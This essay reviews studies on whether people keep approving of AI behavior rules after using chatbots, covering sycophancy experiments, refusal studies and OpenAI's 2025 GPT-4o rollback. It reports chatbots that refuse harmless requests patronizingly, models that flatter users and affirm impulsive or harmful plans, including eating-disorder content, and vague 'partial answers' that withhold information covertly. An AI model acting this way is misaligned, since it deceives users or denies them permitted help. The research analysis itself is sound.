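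Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that a person's own appraisal of a preference shows whether it is. Relying on that appraisal avoids telling users that they don't know their own minds. But if months of using AI have changed the standards they apply, their appraisal is open to the same doubt as their approval.

Regret is a more specific warning sign. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They judged harm by whether people saw their situation accurately and acted on their own values, not by whether their behavior changed. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

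The potential for severe distortion of beliefs, the most common kind of distortion, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and the researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments. This is only weak evidence against the fourth view, because a single conversation rarely reveals what someone valued before it, and people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that looked only at ratings would have counted them among its better conversations.

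Comparing people who have lived under opposite rules would avoid relying on their insight into their own minds. Suppose half of a group uses an assistant that flatters and half uses one that doesn't. If each half comes to approve of the assistant it used, approval mostly reflects exposure. If both halves come to favor the same rule, they have more likely learned something about it.

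## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

Nobody appears to have asked the same people about an AI behavior rule before and after they lived with it, but three research teams have gone back to the same people after they had some experience with AI. In one study, people stood by nearly everything they had written about AI almost two years earlier. In another, people became noticeably more accepting of friendship with chatbots in five days.

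### PRISM's participants reread their answers

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back the people who had written short "constitutions" for an AI in late 2023. In September 2025, about 22 months later, 530 of the original 1,500 took part in a new experiment, comparing four chatbots in a session that lasted 52 minutes on average. Near the end, the researchers showed each person their old text and asked whether it still represented their preferences. Most agreed or strongly agreed that it did (488 of 530, or 92 percent).

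These people had gained a lot of experience with AI in between. The share using a language model every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19 to 2 percent. If using AI usually led people to reject their earlier principles, some sign of it should have appeared here.

The researchers also invited everyone to edit the text until it matched their current preferences, and 248 people (47 percent) did. At least 206 of them had first agreed that their text still represented them, since only 42 people had not agreed.

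Editors changed 121 characters on average, counting every character they added, deleted or replaced. That is about half the length of a typical original answer, which averaged 40 words, or perhaps 230 characters, though Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small. Edit sizes varied widely, and a few long additions probably raised the average.

The kind of change people made matters more than its size. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to sort the edits into nine kinds, and one person's edits could fall into several. The table groups similar kinds and adds what each would mean for the earlier rule.

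| What the edit did | What happened to the earlier rule |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling or phrasing | Unchanged |
| Added wishes about evidence, tone, personal tailoring or the form of answers | Kept, with others added |
| Added or tightened limits on harmful content or on the AI's role | Kept or made stricter |
| Made a rule depend on the topic or task | Kept for some situations |
| Added exceptions to a rule | Weakened |
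| Deleted a rule or replaced it | Dropped |

Only the last row clearly shows that someone stopped approving of a rule, but adding an exception can matter nearly as much. For example, someone might have written "never give medical advice" in 2023 and added "except about minor problems" in 2025. They could reasonably say that the text still represented them, but a company that had adopted their original rule would now be refusing to answer questions they wanted answered.

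The team also grouped the topics in the texts into 20 clusters. The share of people asking for guidance tailored to them rose from 42 to 50 percent, and no other cluster grew significantly. The experiment may have contributed to this rise, because participants had just spent most of an hour judging how personalized each chatbot seemed. The comparison could also easily miss changes of mind, because the team counted the 282 people who didn't edit their text as having identical preferences in both years.

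### Why 92 percent may be too high

Showing people their old answer encourages them to agree with it, because disowning their own words is uncomfortable and rewriting them takes effort at the end of a long session.

Other researchers avoid this by hiding the earlier answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their first choices. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on strong ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up repeatedly, with the patients and their details in a new order each time.

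The equivalent for PRISM would be to have people write a new text before seeing the old one. That would create the opposite problem, because someone might write a different 40 words a week later without having changed their mind. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the answers probably reflected what people had recently seen or heard about AI. To measure how much answers vary anyway, researchers would need a second group who wrote both texts within a few days.

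The 530 people who returned may also differ from the 970 who did not. People who had come to dislike AI would have had less reason to spend an hour talking to chatbots. If only 70 percent of those who did not return would have stood by their texts, the overall figure would be 78 percent.

The texts were also general enough that few people would have had reason to reject them. About half mentioned truthfulness, for example, and few people would probably stop wanting that after two years with ChatGPT.

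Most importantly, nobody had lived with a system that followed their text, so the 92 percent doesn't measure whether approval lasts after such experience. Some participants did briefly use something similar, because one of the four chatbots received a profile of the participant, and for roughly half of them that profile drew partly on their 2023 text. They talked to it for a few minutes at a time without knowing which chatbot it was. Across all versions of this chatbot, including those given only a person's demographics, participants preferred its opening reply in 18 percent of trials, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues attribute much of its unpopularity to its shorter replies, so this is poor evidence that people disliked their own rules.

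People's tastes in replies also lasted, at least in part. The researchers had trained two of the chatbots on ratings that PRISM's participants gave in 2023. Participants chose an opening reply from one of these two in 60 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The chatbot that adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than the one that had learned from everyone's, so the tastes that lasted were probably mostly shared.

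The two trained chatbots also flattered people more, and participants rated conversations with more flattery higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. A participant could have given flattery high ratings for most of an hour and then reaffirmed a request for honesty.

The follow-up counts against any version of the first or fourth view in which using AI makes people abandon their broad principles. It provides little evidence about whether objectors come to accept rules, because the researchers did not ask people about rules they had opposed. It fits the third view well, since people can easily keep approving of a description that leaves most of the behavior open.

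### Five days of talking about relationships

Answers to narrower questions changed more. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a topic, such as setting boundaries or showing affection. Before the first conversation and after the last, participants rated their comfort with four statements about what is acceptable for people to do with AI.

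The Google DeepMind researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. The basic version kept no information between sessions. The memory version received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the profile version received a description based on a long questionnaire the participant filled in beforehand.

| It is acceptable for people to... | Average change, all participants | Memory version compared with basic | Profile version compared with basic |
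|---|---|---|---|
| seek advice from AI | +0.17 | −0.22* | −0.15* |
| seek emotional support and care from AI | +0.45 | −0.18* | −0.03 |
| have friendships with AI | +0.47 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| share intimate information with AI | +0.74 | −0.10 | −0.14 |

The figures are points on the rating scale, and the comparisons between versions adjust for people's starting views. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, but these tests were exploratory and the researchers did not correct for running several tests.

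Acceptance rose for all four statements, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether it would have risen without one. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Others had been paid to confide in a chatbot for a week and may have wanted to see that as reasonable, much as Laurin's participants seemed to rationalize new laws. A general tendency to give higher ratings the second time would not easily explain why acceptance of sharing intimate information rose four times as much as acceptance of seeking advice. But acceptance of seeking advice may have started so high that it had little room to rise.

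The differences between the groups are better evidence about cause, because people were randomly assigned to the versions. If the groups started with equal acceptance of seeking advice, it rose by roughly 0.29 points with the basic version, 0.14 with the profile version and 0.07 with the memory version. The kind of chatbot people used therefore seems to have affected what they came to accept, as the fourth view predicts.

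But users of the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations ended up less accepting of seeking advice and care from AI than users of the basic version, even though a chatbot with memory might seem the most likely to make closeness with AI feel normal. People who used either personalized version were also less willing to act on the chatbot's advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know people too soon may feel intrusive. This can only be part of the explanation, because the memory version had nothing to remember in the first session, though it already had instructions to personalize its replies.

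Participants also rated the chatbot every day. They found it more competent and useful as the week went on, but their ratings of how appropriately it behaved hardly changed, even though their views of what people may do with AI shifted. Shi and colleagues likewise found that people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT for a month increasingly preferred AI listeners.

The four statements are about how people may use AI, not how AI should behave. Someone can accept friendships with chatbots and still want a rule that chatbots must never claim to be human. People also gave their last ratings at the end of the final session, when the conversations were fresh, so some of the change may have faded afterwards.

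### Working for an algorithm

A field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv included people who had not had the experience being studied. The experiment covered about 1,500 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. King's College London summarizes the results in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

In February 2023, the workers said how far they supported replacing human officials with algorithms in decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets parole and who receives food stamps. They also said which of two tasks they would like to do next, one paying $1 and the other $3. Three days later, either an algorithm or a named staff member told them whether they were suitable for the $3 task. The researchers had assigned both the task and the apparent decision-maker at random. Four to seven days after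 the task, what seemed to be a different employer asked the workers about government algorithms again.

People with an algorithm as a boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort than people with a human boss. But their support for algorithms in government was no different, whether the algorithm had given them the better job or turned them down.

Information did change their opinions. The workers read eight expert comments and rated their tone. Some read mostly about the benefits of AI, some mostly about its risks, and the rest about fashion. Days later, those who had read about the benefits were more supportive of government algorithms than those who had read about fashion, even among people who were skeptical at the start. Support for using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 percentage points higher among those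 who had read about benefits and 8 points lower among those who had read about risks. Opinions on using algorithms in parole decisions barely changed.

The first view depends on feelings carrying over into approval, but workers resented the algorithm's decision without turning against algorithms in general. The result also counts against the simplest version of the second view, in which people come to accept a technology just by being subject to it. It counts less against the version in which they learn what a policy achieves, as Yang's participants did when they read about New York's toll. If eight comments can change an opinion for several days, many people probably didn't hold it firmly, which supports the third view.

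Experience may still matter. The workers had one brief encounter with an algorithm, which taught them nothing about whether algorithms make fair parole decisions, so they had little reason to connect the two. Someone whose everyday assistant has a rule against flattery has much more reason to connect that experience with a question about the rule.

### How principles can hold while norms change

A woman might have written in 2023 that an AI should be kind and honest and should never pretend to be a person. She might then have talked to a chatbot most evenings through a divorce and come to see confiding in a machine as sensible rather than sad. If a researcher showed her the old text, she could still sincerely agree with all of it, because it didn't mention confiding.

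Her principles can also stay the same while their relative importance changes. Kindness and honesty sometimes conflict, and people writing 40 words rarely say which should take priority. If she still values honesty but now wants a chatbot to be gentler about her mistakes, she would judge a rule against flattery differently.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measured change differently. PRISM-X asked people only once, in 2025, whether their old text still represented them, so someone with a few new reservations could answer "agree" and count among the 92 percent. Akbulut and colleagues asked the same questions before and after, so any movement on the rating scale counted. An average change also doesn't show how many people moved into approval. Suppose 100 people rate a norm from 1 to 7, where 5 or more means approval, and 47 of them move up by one point. The average rises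 by 0.47 whether all 47 move from 4 to 5, which raises approval by 47 percentage points, or from 5 to 6, which leaves it unchanged.

A company checking whether users still approve of its rules would therefore learn little by asking again whether AI should be honest or respectful. It would learn more by asking a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot may say it missed the user. The evidence so far suggests that opinions on closeness to AI can shift within days. Opinions on high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as parole, seem harder to change. Approval of a rule against helping someone build a bomb may be similarly stable, though none of the three studies asked about such a rule.

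## Do people still choose a rule when it works against them?

Someone can approve of a rule for years and still look for a way around it. Many drivers who want a low speed limit on their own street ignore the one on the next street. If people treat AI behavior rules this way, their ratings and choices will count against rules they still support. Surveys about driverless cars show this pattern clearly, and researchers have since studied how people react to flattery and refusals from chatbots.

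### The car that sacrifices its passenger

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans. They asked what a driverless car should do if it could avoid hitting a group of pedestrians only by swerving and killing its passenger.

In the first survey, 76 percent of the 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties), their median answer for the most moral way to program the cars was 85. Approval depended on the number of lives at stake. In the second survey, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

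The third survey asked people to imagine being in the car themselves, in some cases with a relative. Even those who imagined a relative aboard rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the morality scale. But the median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

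In the fourth study, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy for themselves.

An invented example shows why this isn't a contradiction. Suppose a city has a million residents, who all walk and ride in driverless cars. Each year, ten cars must either kill their one passenger or kill ten pedestrians. Each resident's risk of death is 100 in a million if every car protects its passenger, because 100 pedestrians die, but only 10 in a million if every car sacrifices its passenger, because ten passengers die. The table shows one resident's risk of death per million, depending on which car she buys.

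| | Everyone else's car sacrifices its passenger | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Her car sacrifices its passenger | 10 | 110 |
| Her car protects its passenger | 0 | 100 |

A person is safer in a car that protects her, whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses that car, everyone's risk is 100 instead of 10. This is a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if all follow a rule, but each person gains by being exempt. She can sincerely want the rule for the city and still want an exemption for herself.

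Participants also disliked the idea of legally requiring everyone to follow the rule, which is how governments often deal with social dilemmas. In the fifth survey, they rated the sacrifice as moral (a median of 70 out of 100), but their agreement with requiring it by law averaged only about 40 even in the most favorable case. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that if driverless cars prevent most accidents, a regulation that discourages people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents.

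Surveys about AI could have the same problem. Like the 76 percent in the first survey, people who say how "an AI" should behave may be giving a moral opinion about machines in general. A company's rule is closer to the regulation, because it also applies to the person who answered.

Other researchers think the gap is smaller than it looks. A commentary, also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the scenarios left out information and that the questions about buying a car helped produce the conflict. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimized casualties, and most cars carry only one person. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, found people surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves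 in driving dilemmas.

People's answers also depend on whose perspective they take. In the experiments reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, though most of them still favored sacrificing the passenger. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* suggests that the gap between approving of a rule and buying a car that follows it may close if people explicitly consider both perspectives.

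Participants had not owned such a car, so both sides of the gap were also predictions. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the results reflected opinion on a very new issue and might not last. People's choices between chatbots are easier to study because people can try several in one sitting.

### What people want from an AI and from a friend

A rule against helping with dangerous requests poses much the same dilemma as the car. Everyone is safer if chatbots refuse to explain poisons to strangers, but each person would find an exception for themselves convenient. A rule against flattery mostly protects the user from bad advice, so someone who approves of it and then picks a flattering chatbot is giving in to temptation mostly at their own risk.

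Few surveys have asked people directly about flattery. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an AI and found that truthfulness was by far the most common request. Eighteen percent did not want the AI to influence users' opinions, a category that included bias. None of the 1,500 participants asked for self-respect or social recognition, which are close to what flattery offers. But 22 percent asked for politeness, and people who want the truth may still want it put gently.

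Ibrahim and colleagues found in a three-week trial that flattering AI made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. They first tested what people wanted from AI by having 228 people describe a personal situation they would like advice on. Some then rated how important different kinds of support would be in a conversation with an AI, and others rated them for a conversation with someone close to them. People rating the human conversation cared much more about receiving understanding and care (a gap of 0.77 standard deviations) and having their strengths recognized (0.64). Both groups wanted practical advice about equally.

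In the next experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a flattering or a neutral version of GPT-4o. They rated the flattering version higher for understanding and care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognizing their strengths (by 0.73), but no higher for practical advice. The flattering version was therefore rated higher for the kinds of support that people had mainly wanted from friends and family.

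### Liking an AI that takes your side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum and read a single reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior.

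People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9 percent more and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. In the live conversations, people rated the flattering replies roughly half a point higher in quality on a seven-point scale. Those who had talked to the flattering AI were also about one point more convinced afterward that they had been right, and half a point less willing to make amends.

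Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved, so the results may partly reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a preference for flattery. They did not include a neutral version because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

Participants may also not have realized that the AI was flattering them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they rated the flattering and non-flattering AI as equally objective. Chatbots rarely tell users outright that they are right. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have lied to a girlfriend for two years about being unemployed, the model credited the user with a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called flattering models "fair" or "honest". Someone who approves of a rule against flattery could rate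 such an AI highly because they believe it follows the rule.

These experiments also show that flattery can harm people other than the user. When users wrote to the other person in their dispute, 75 percent of those who had received a critical reply from the AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received a flattering one. Candor is therefore a little like the driverless-car dilemma, because a woman may want her brother's chatbot to tell him he owes her an apology but want her own to take her side.

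People who enjoy flattery could also make it more common for everyone, because companies train models on users' preferences. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes a user who preferred a lot of affirmation and told others that they would get "irritatingly sycophantic responses" as a result. Other users had stopped talking to AI about emotional matters.

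The effect on training may be smaller than this user supposed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzed three large collections of people's choices between chatbot replies. The replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest differences were often in conversations where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Sycophancy means affirming people whether or not they deserve it, so people who reward an AI for agreeing when they are right aren't violating a rule against flattery.

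### Three weeks with a flatterer, or without one

Preferences formed in a single conversation might fade with use. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues helps check whether they do. It compared the flattering and neutral versions of the AI with a challenging one that questioned people's views. People discussed questionable decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where empty approval could do harm.

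Throughout the three weeks, people with the flattering version felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the other two versions. They also felt more inclined to act on its advice. Their feeling of being understood grew over time, and faster than in the neutral group. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from friends and family.

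In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, warm chatbots lost most of their early advantage over cold ones. That trial varied how friendly the AI was, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three versions of theirs the same instructions on tone and varied how each responded to the user's views. People may tire of a gushing manner sooner than of an AI that agrees with them.

For three weeks, the neutral and challenging groups in effect lived under a rule against flattery. AI surveys leave out that experience, and this study is one of the closest approximations to it so far. About 84 percent of the people who had an AI finished all twelve sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three versions. An AI that questioned their reasoning apparently didn't drive people away, though they were paid to stay. The researchers asked participants about their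 conversations and relationships, but not whether AI should flatter people.

Ibrahim and colleagues then had a separate group of 500 people each describe a situation they wanted advice on and exchange three messages with each of the three versions, labeled A, B and C. Participants then picked the version they would most want to continue talking to. Of the 500, 273 (54.6 percent) picked the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance.

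People who chose it were more likely than others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective. Many people therefore seem to have recognized the value of candor, but a majority still preferred to continue with the AI that made them feel understood.

But 227 of the 500 chose one of the less flattering versions, and the study's test statistic implies that they split fairly evenly between the two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that users in general reject candor. People also had only three messages in which to find out whether the advice was any good.

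More importantly, none of the participants had first endorsed a rule against flattery. Suppose 350 of the 500 would have approved of one. The share of these supporters who chose something other than the flattering version could then be anywhere from 22 percent, if all 273 people who chose the flattering version were supporters, to 65 percent, if the 273 included all 150 opponents and only 123 supporters.

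People also seem to want only so much flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants used a chatbot without knowing which model it was or what instructions it had. They then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task, and some of them got their choice. A version instructed to be more sycophantic was slightly less popular than the ordinary one. Participants preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, but not because it flattered them more. A similar limit may help explain the backlash, described in LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, against a GPT-4o update so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it.

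This result is compatible with the choice experiment because the two studies started from different baselines. Ibrahim and colleagues created their neutral version by removing validating language from a model's replies, so it was probably less agreeable than the chatbots people normally use. People may like more affirmation than a strictly neutral AI gives them, but no more than an ordinary chatbot already gives. Users' reactions to a "do not flatter" rule would probably depend heavily on how much of that ordinary affirmation the company chose to remove.

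### Refusals of bad and good requests

Few people enjoy a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a chatbot refuses matters. Their 480 American participants each judged eight exchanges, for 3,840 evaluations.

Each exchange began with a harmless-looking question and a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, one question asked which documents are needed to verify someone's identity, and the motive was either a notary's need to prepare a client for a signing or a criminal's plan to impersonate someone. The participant then saw a reply and rated it from 1 to 7. The reply was a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal with an offer of something related, or a "partial" answer. Partial answers seemed cooperative but were vague and left out anything a person could act on.

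The table shows average ratings calculated from the study's estimates, with good and bad motives combined.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
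| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Among the replies that left something out, they clearly preferred the partial answer. It raised frustration by 1.11 points compared with a full answer, while a flat refusal raised it by 2.85.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the motive made almost no difference to people's ratings overall. But their estimates imply that people rated a flat refusal about one point more ethically appropriate when the motive was bad than when it was good (roughly 4.1 versus 3.1). Participants therefore kept some sense of when a refusal was called for, but they still rated full answers to people with bad motives at about 5.8.

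The study is better evidence that people dislike unnecessary refusals than that they want help with dangerous requests. The questions were innocent, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are, even when the motives were bad, such as writing a misleading speech about vaccines. The researchers also checked that every reply was free of harmful content. Someone could firmly support refusing to help build a bomb and still think that a chatbot should explain vaccines to anyone who asks, so the results don't show that people reject safety rules.

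The participants' motives were also imaginary. Someone playing an identity thief lost nothing when the chatbot refused, and the researchers could not check whether people stayed in character. Real users with an urgent need might be much angrier, or they might be more understanding if they could see why their question looked suspicious.

The popularity of partial answers conflicts with what people say about honesty. A partial answer withholds information without admitting it, yet participants rated it about as transparent as a refusal with reasons. As with flattery, they may not have noticed what the chatbot was doing. A company that followed these ratings could end up with refusals that users like only because they don't recognize them as refusals.

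At the end of the study, participants said which kinds of request chatbots should refuse, such as those that violate privacy or spread false information. Their tolerance varied by category. Zheng and colleagues do not report whether people who wanted chatbots to refuse a certain kind of request were happier when a chatbot refused one. That comparison would have shown whether people find it easier to accept a rule being applied when they support it.

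### Refusals in conversations about mental health

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which chatbots refused real users who sought mental-health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced such a refusal.

Survey participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for effects within hours and 4.07, close to the midpoint of 4, for effects over days, weeks or longer. This suggests that people expect the effects of refusals to improve with time, but the long-term ratings were guesses about someone else's life. Most of the descriptions were also of bad experiences, because Tang and colleagues collected them from news reports and Reddit.

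The interviews are more informative because they include people's accounts of what happened after a refusal. One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT refused to continue a conversation, and felt he was losing a friend. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. He considered himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center.

Another participant decided that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. A later survey of only ChatGPT users about its refusals would miss this person.

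Some complaints were about how the chatbot had interpreted a request. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though a couple hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this patronizing because he already knew he could see a doctor. But he understood that companies need safeguards against people who try to trick their models, so he wasn't asking for a chatbot without limits.

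One woman's experience qualifies the finding that people like partial answers best. She told the researchers that a soft refusal, which steers the conversation elsewhere, can feel gentler to newcomers. But over time she learned to recognize its stock phrases, and she felt they spoiled the voice she had come to rely on for support. She now preferred hard refusals because she could at least tell what was happening, even though the first ones had made her feel ashamed. Zheng and colleagues showed participants each kind of refusal, including the partial answer, only once, so their study could not detect a change like hers.

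These accounts come from six users who volunteered, so they can't show how common each reaction is. But they show that anger at a refusal can turn into acceptance, and that a refusal style people prefer at first can become the one they trust least.

### When disliking a refusal means rejecting the rule

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't show whether the user still approves of the rule behind it. Suppose a nurse gives one when a chatbot won't tell her the lethal dose of a drug. She may be annoyed at the delay, or she may think the chatbot misapplied a good rule, because she needed the figure to keep a patient safe. She may want an exception for nurses, or she may think chatbots should answer this question for everybody. Only in the last case has she clearly stopped approving of the rule.

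One way to tell them apart is to ask whether she would want the chatbot to give a stranger the same answer. If she says no, she still supports the rule but wants an exemption from it, as the participants in the driverless-car surveys did. If she also wanted exemptions for doctors, novelists, worried parents and anyone else with a plausible reason, the rule would stop almost nobody, and it would be harder to say that she still supported it.

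Ratings of refusals also come only from people who have just been refused. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 80 percent support its rule on dangerous requests. In one month it refuses 100 of them, who all rate the refusal, and 70 give it a thumbs-down. The ratings are 70 percent negative, but even if all 70 used to support the rule and now oppose it, support among all users would fall only from 80 percent to 79.3. The other 9,900 users had no refusal to rate, and neither did anyone the rule protected from harm.

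The question about a stranger is less useful for a rule against flattery. Someone who wants candid chatbots for other people but always chooses a flattering one for herself has, in practice, given up the rule's protection. It would be odd to say she still approves of the rule for her own use.

An occasional request for flattery is weak evidence that someone dislikes a rule against it. OpenAI's Model Spec makes avoiding flattery a default that users can override, so a novelist who asks for praise after a bad day is using the rule as written. Calm people often mispredict what they will want when upset (the hot-cold empathy gap), so even those who sincerely want candor most of the time may make such requests. The setting the novelist returns to when she is calm, and whether she would want the default changed, would be better evidence of her opinion.

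Companies would still be wrong to dismiss every complaint as a wish for special treatment. People usually approve of a rule before they know how often it will apply to them or how well a chatbot will judge borderline cases. A man who supports refusing dangerous requests may find that the rule also interrupts a conversation about getting older. If this keeps happening, he may reasonably decide that he supports the aim but not the company's rule for achieving it.

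## What user revolts against model updates show

User complaints sometimes lead a chatbot company to reverse a decision, as OpenAI did twice in 2025. In April, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users complained that the model flattered them. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which the company described as less sycophantic, and then brought GPT-4o back after users protested.

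The people who protested were a small part of ChatGPT's users, and they had several reasons to protest besides the rule "do not flatter". So although the revolts seem to show that users wanted the rule in spring and rejected it by summer, they are weak evidence of such a reversal.

### An update that did well in tests

The fullest account of the April revolt is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI updated GPT-4o by scoring its replies in several ways and adjusting the model to write more like the replies that scored well. The scores measured, among other things, whether a reply was correct, fit the Model Spec and was liked by users. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

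OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The automated tests looked good, and a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test. Their ratings, side-by-side choices and amount of use suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which none of the tests before launch specifically measured. OpenAI decided to trust the users' ratings over the testers' hunch.

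The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Besides complimenting users, the updated model encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

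The test missed this partly because it mostly recorded people's reactions during use, and people in experiments also tend to rate flattering replies higher. Someone may enjoy being called insightful once but become suspicious when it happens in every conversation. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But change over time can't be the whole explanation, because users complained within days.

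The difference in scale probably mattered too. Suppose 2 percent of users can't stand the flattery and everyone else slightly prefers it. In a test with 10,000 people, 200 dislike the update, and the average rating still goes up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 2 percent of them is 10 million people. A few thousand could fill a forum with complaints. The test would then have measured the average user's preference correctly, even though the complaints were sincere.

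OpenAI has never said how many people complained or whether any of them had been in the test. The episode therefore shows that approval in a short test did not prevent complaints in wider use, but it does not show that people who had liked the update came to dislike it.

This revolt also began after a model broke a rule. OpenAI's Model Spec already required its models to avoid flattery, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). People who complained were in effect asking OpenAI to follow its own document. The company has since promised to hold back a model that behaves badly even when its A/B test results are good.

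### The replacement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from most users' accounts at the same time, without warning.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some people had built their work around a particular model and found that their methods no longer worked. Others felt they had lost someone. One user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life.

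On Sunday, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return, and it did, but only for paying subscribers. In *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called its abrupt removal "a miss". He was surprised by how strongly people felt about a model's personality. OpenAI also promised "plenty of notice" if it ever removed GPT-4o again, according to Built In's *How OpenAI Alienated Its Best Users With ChatGPT-5*.

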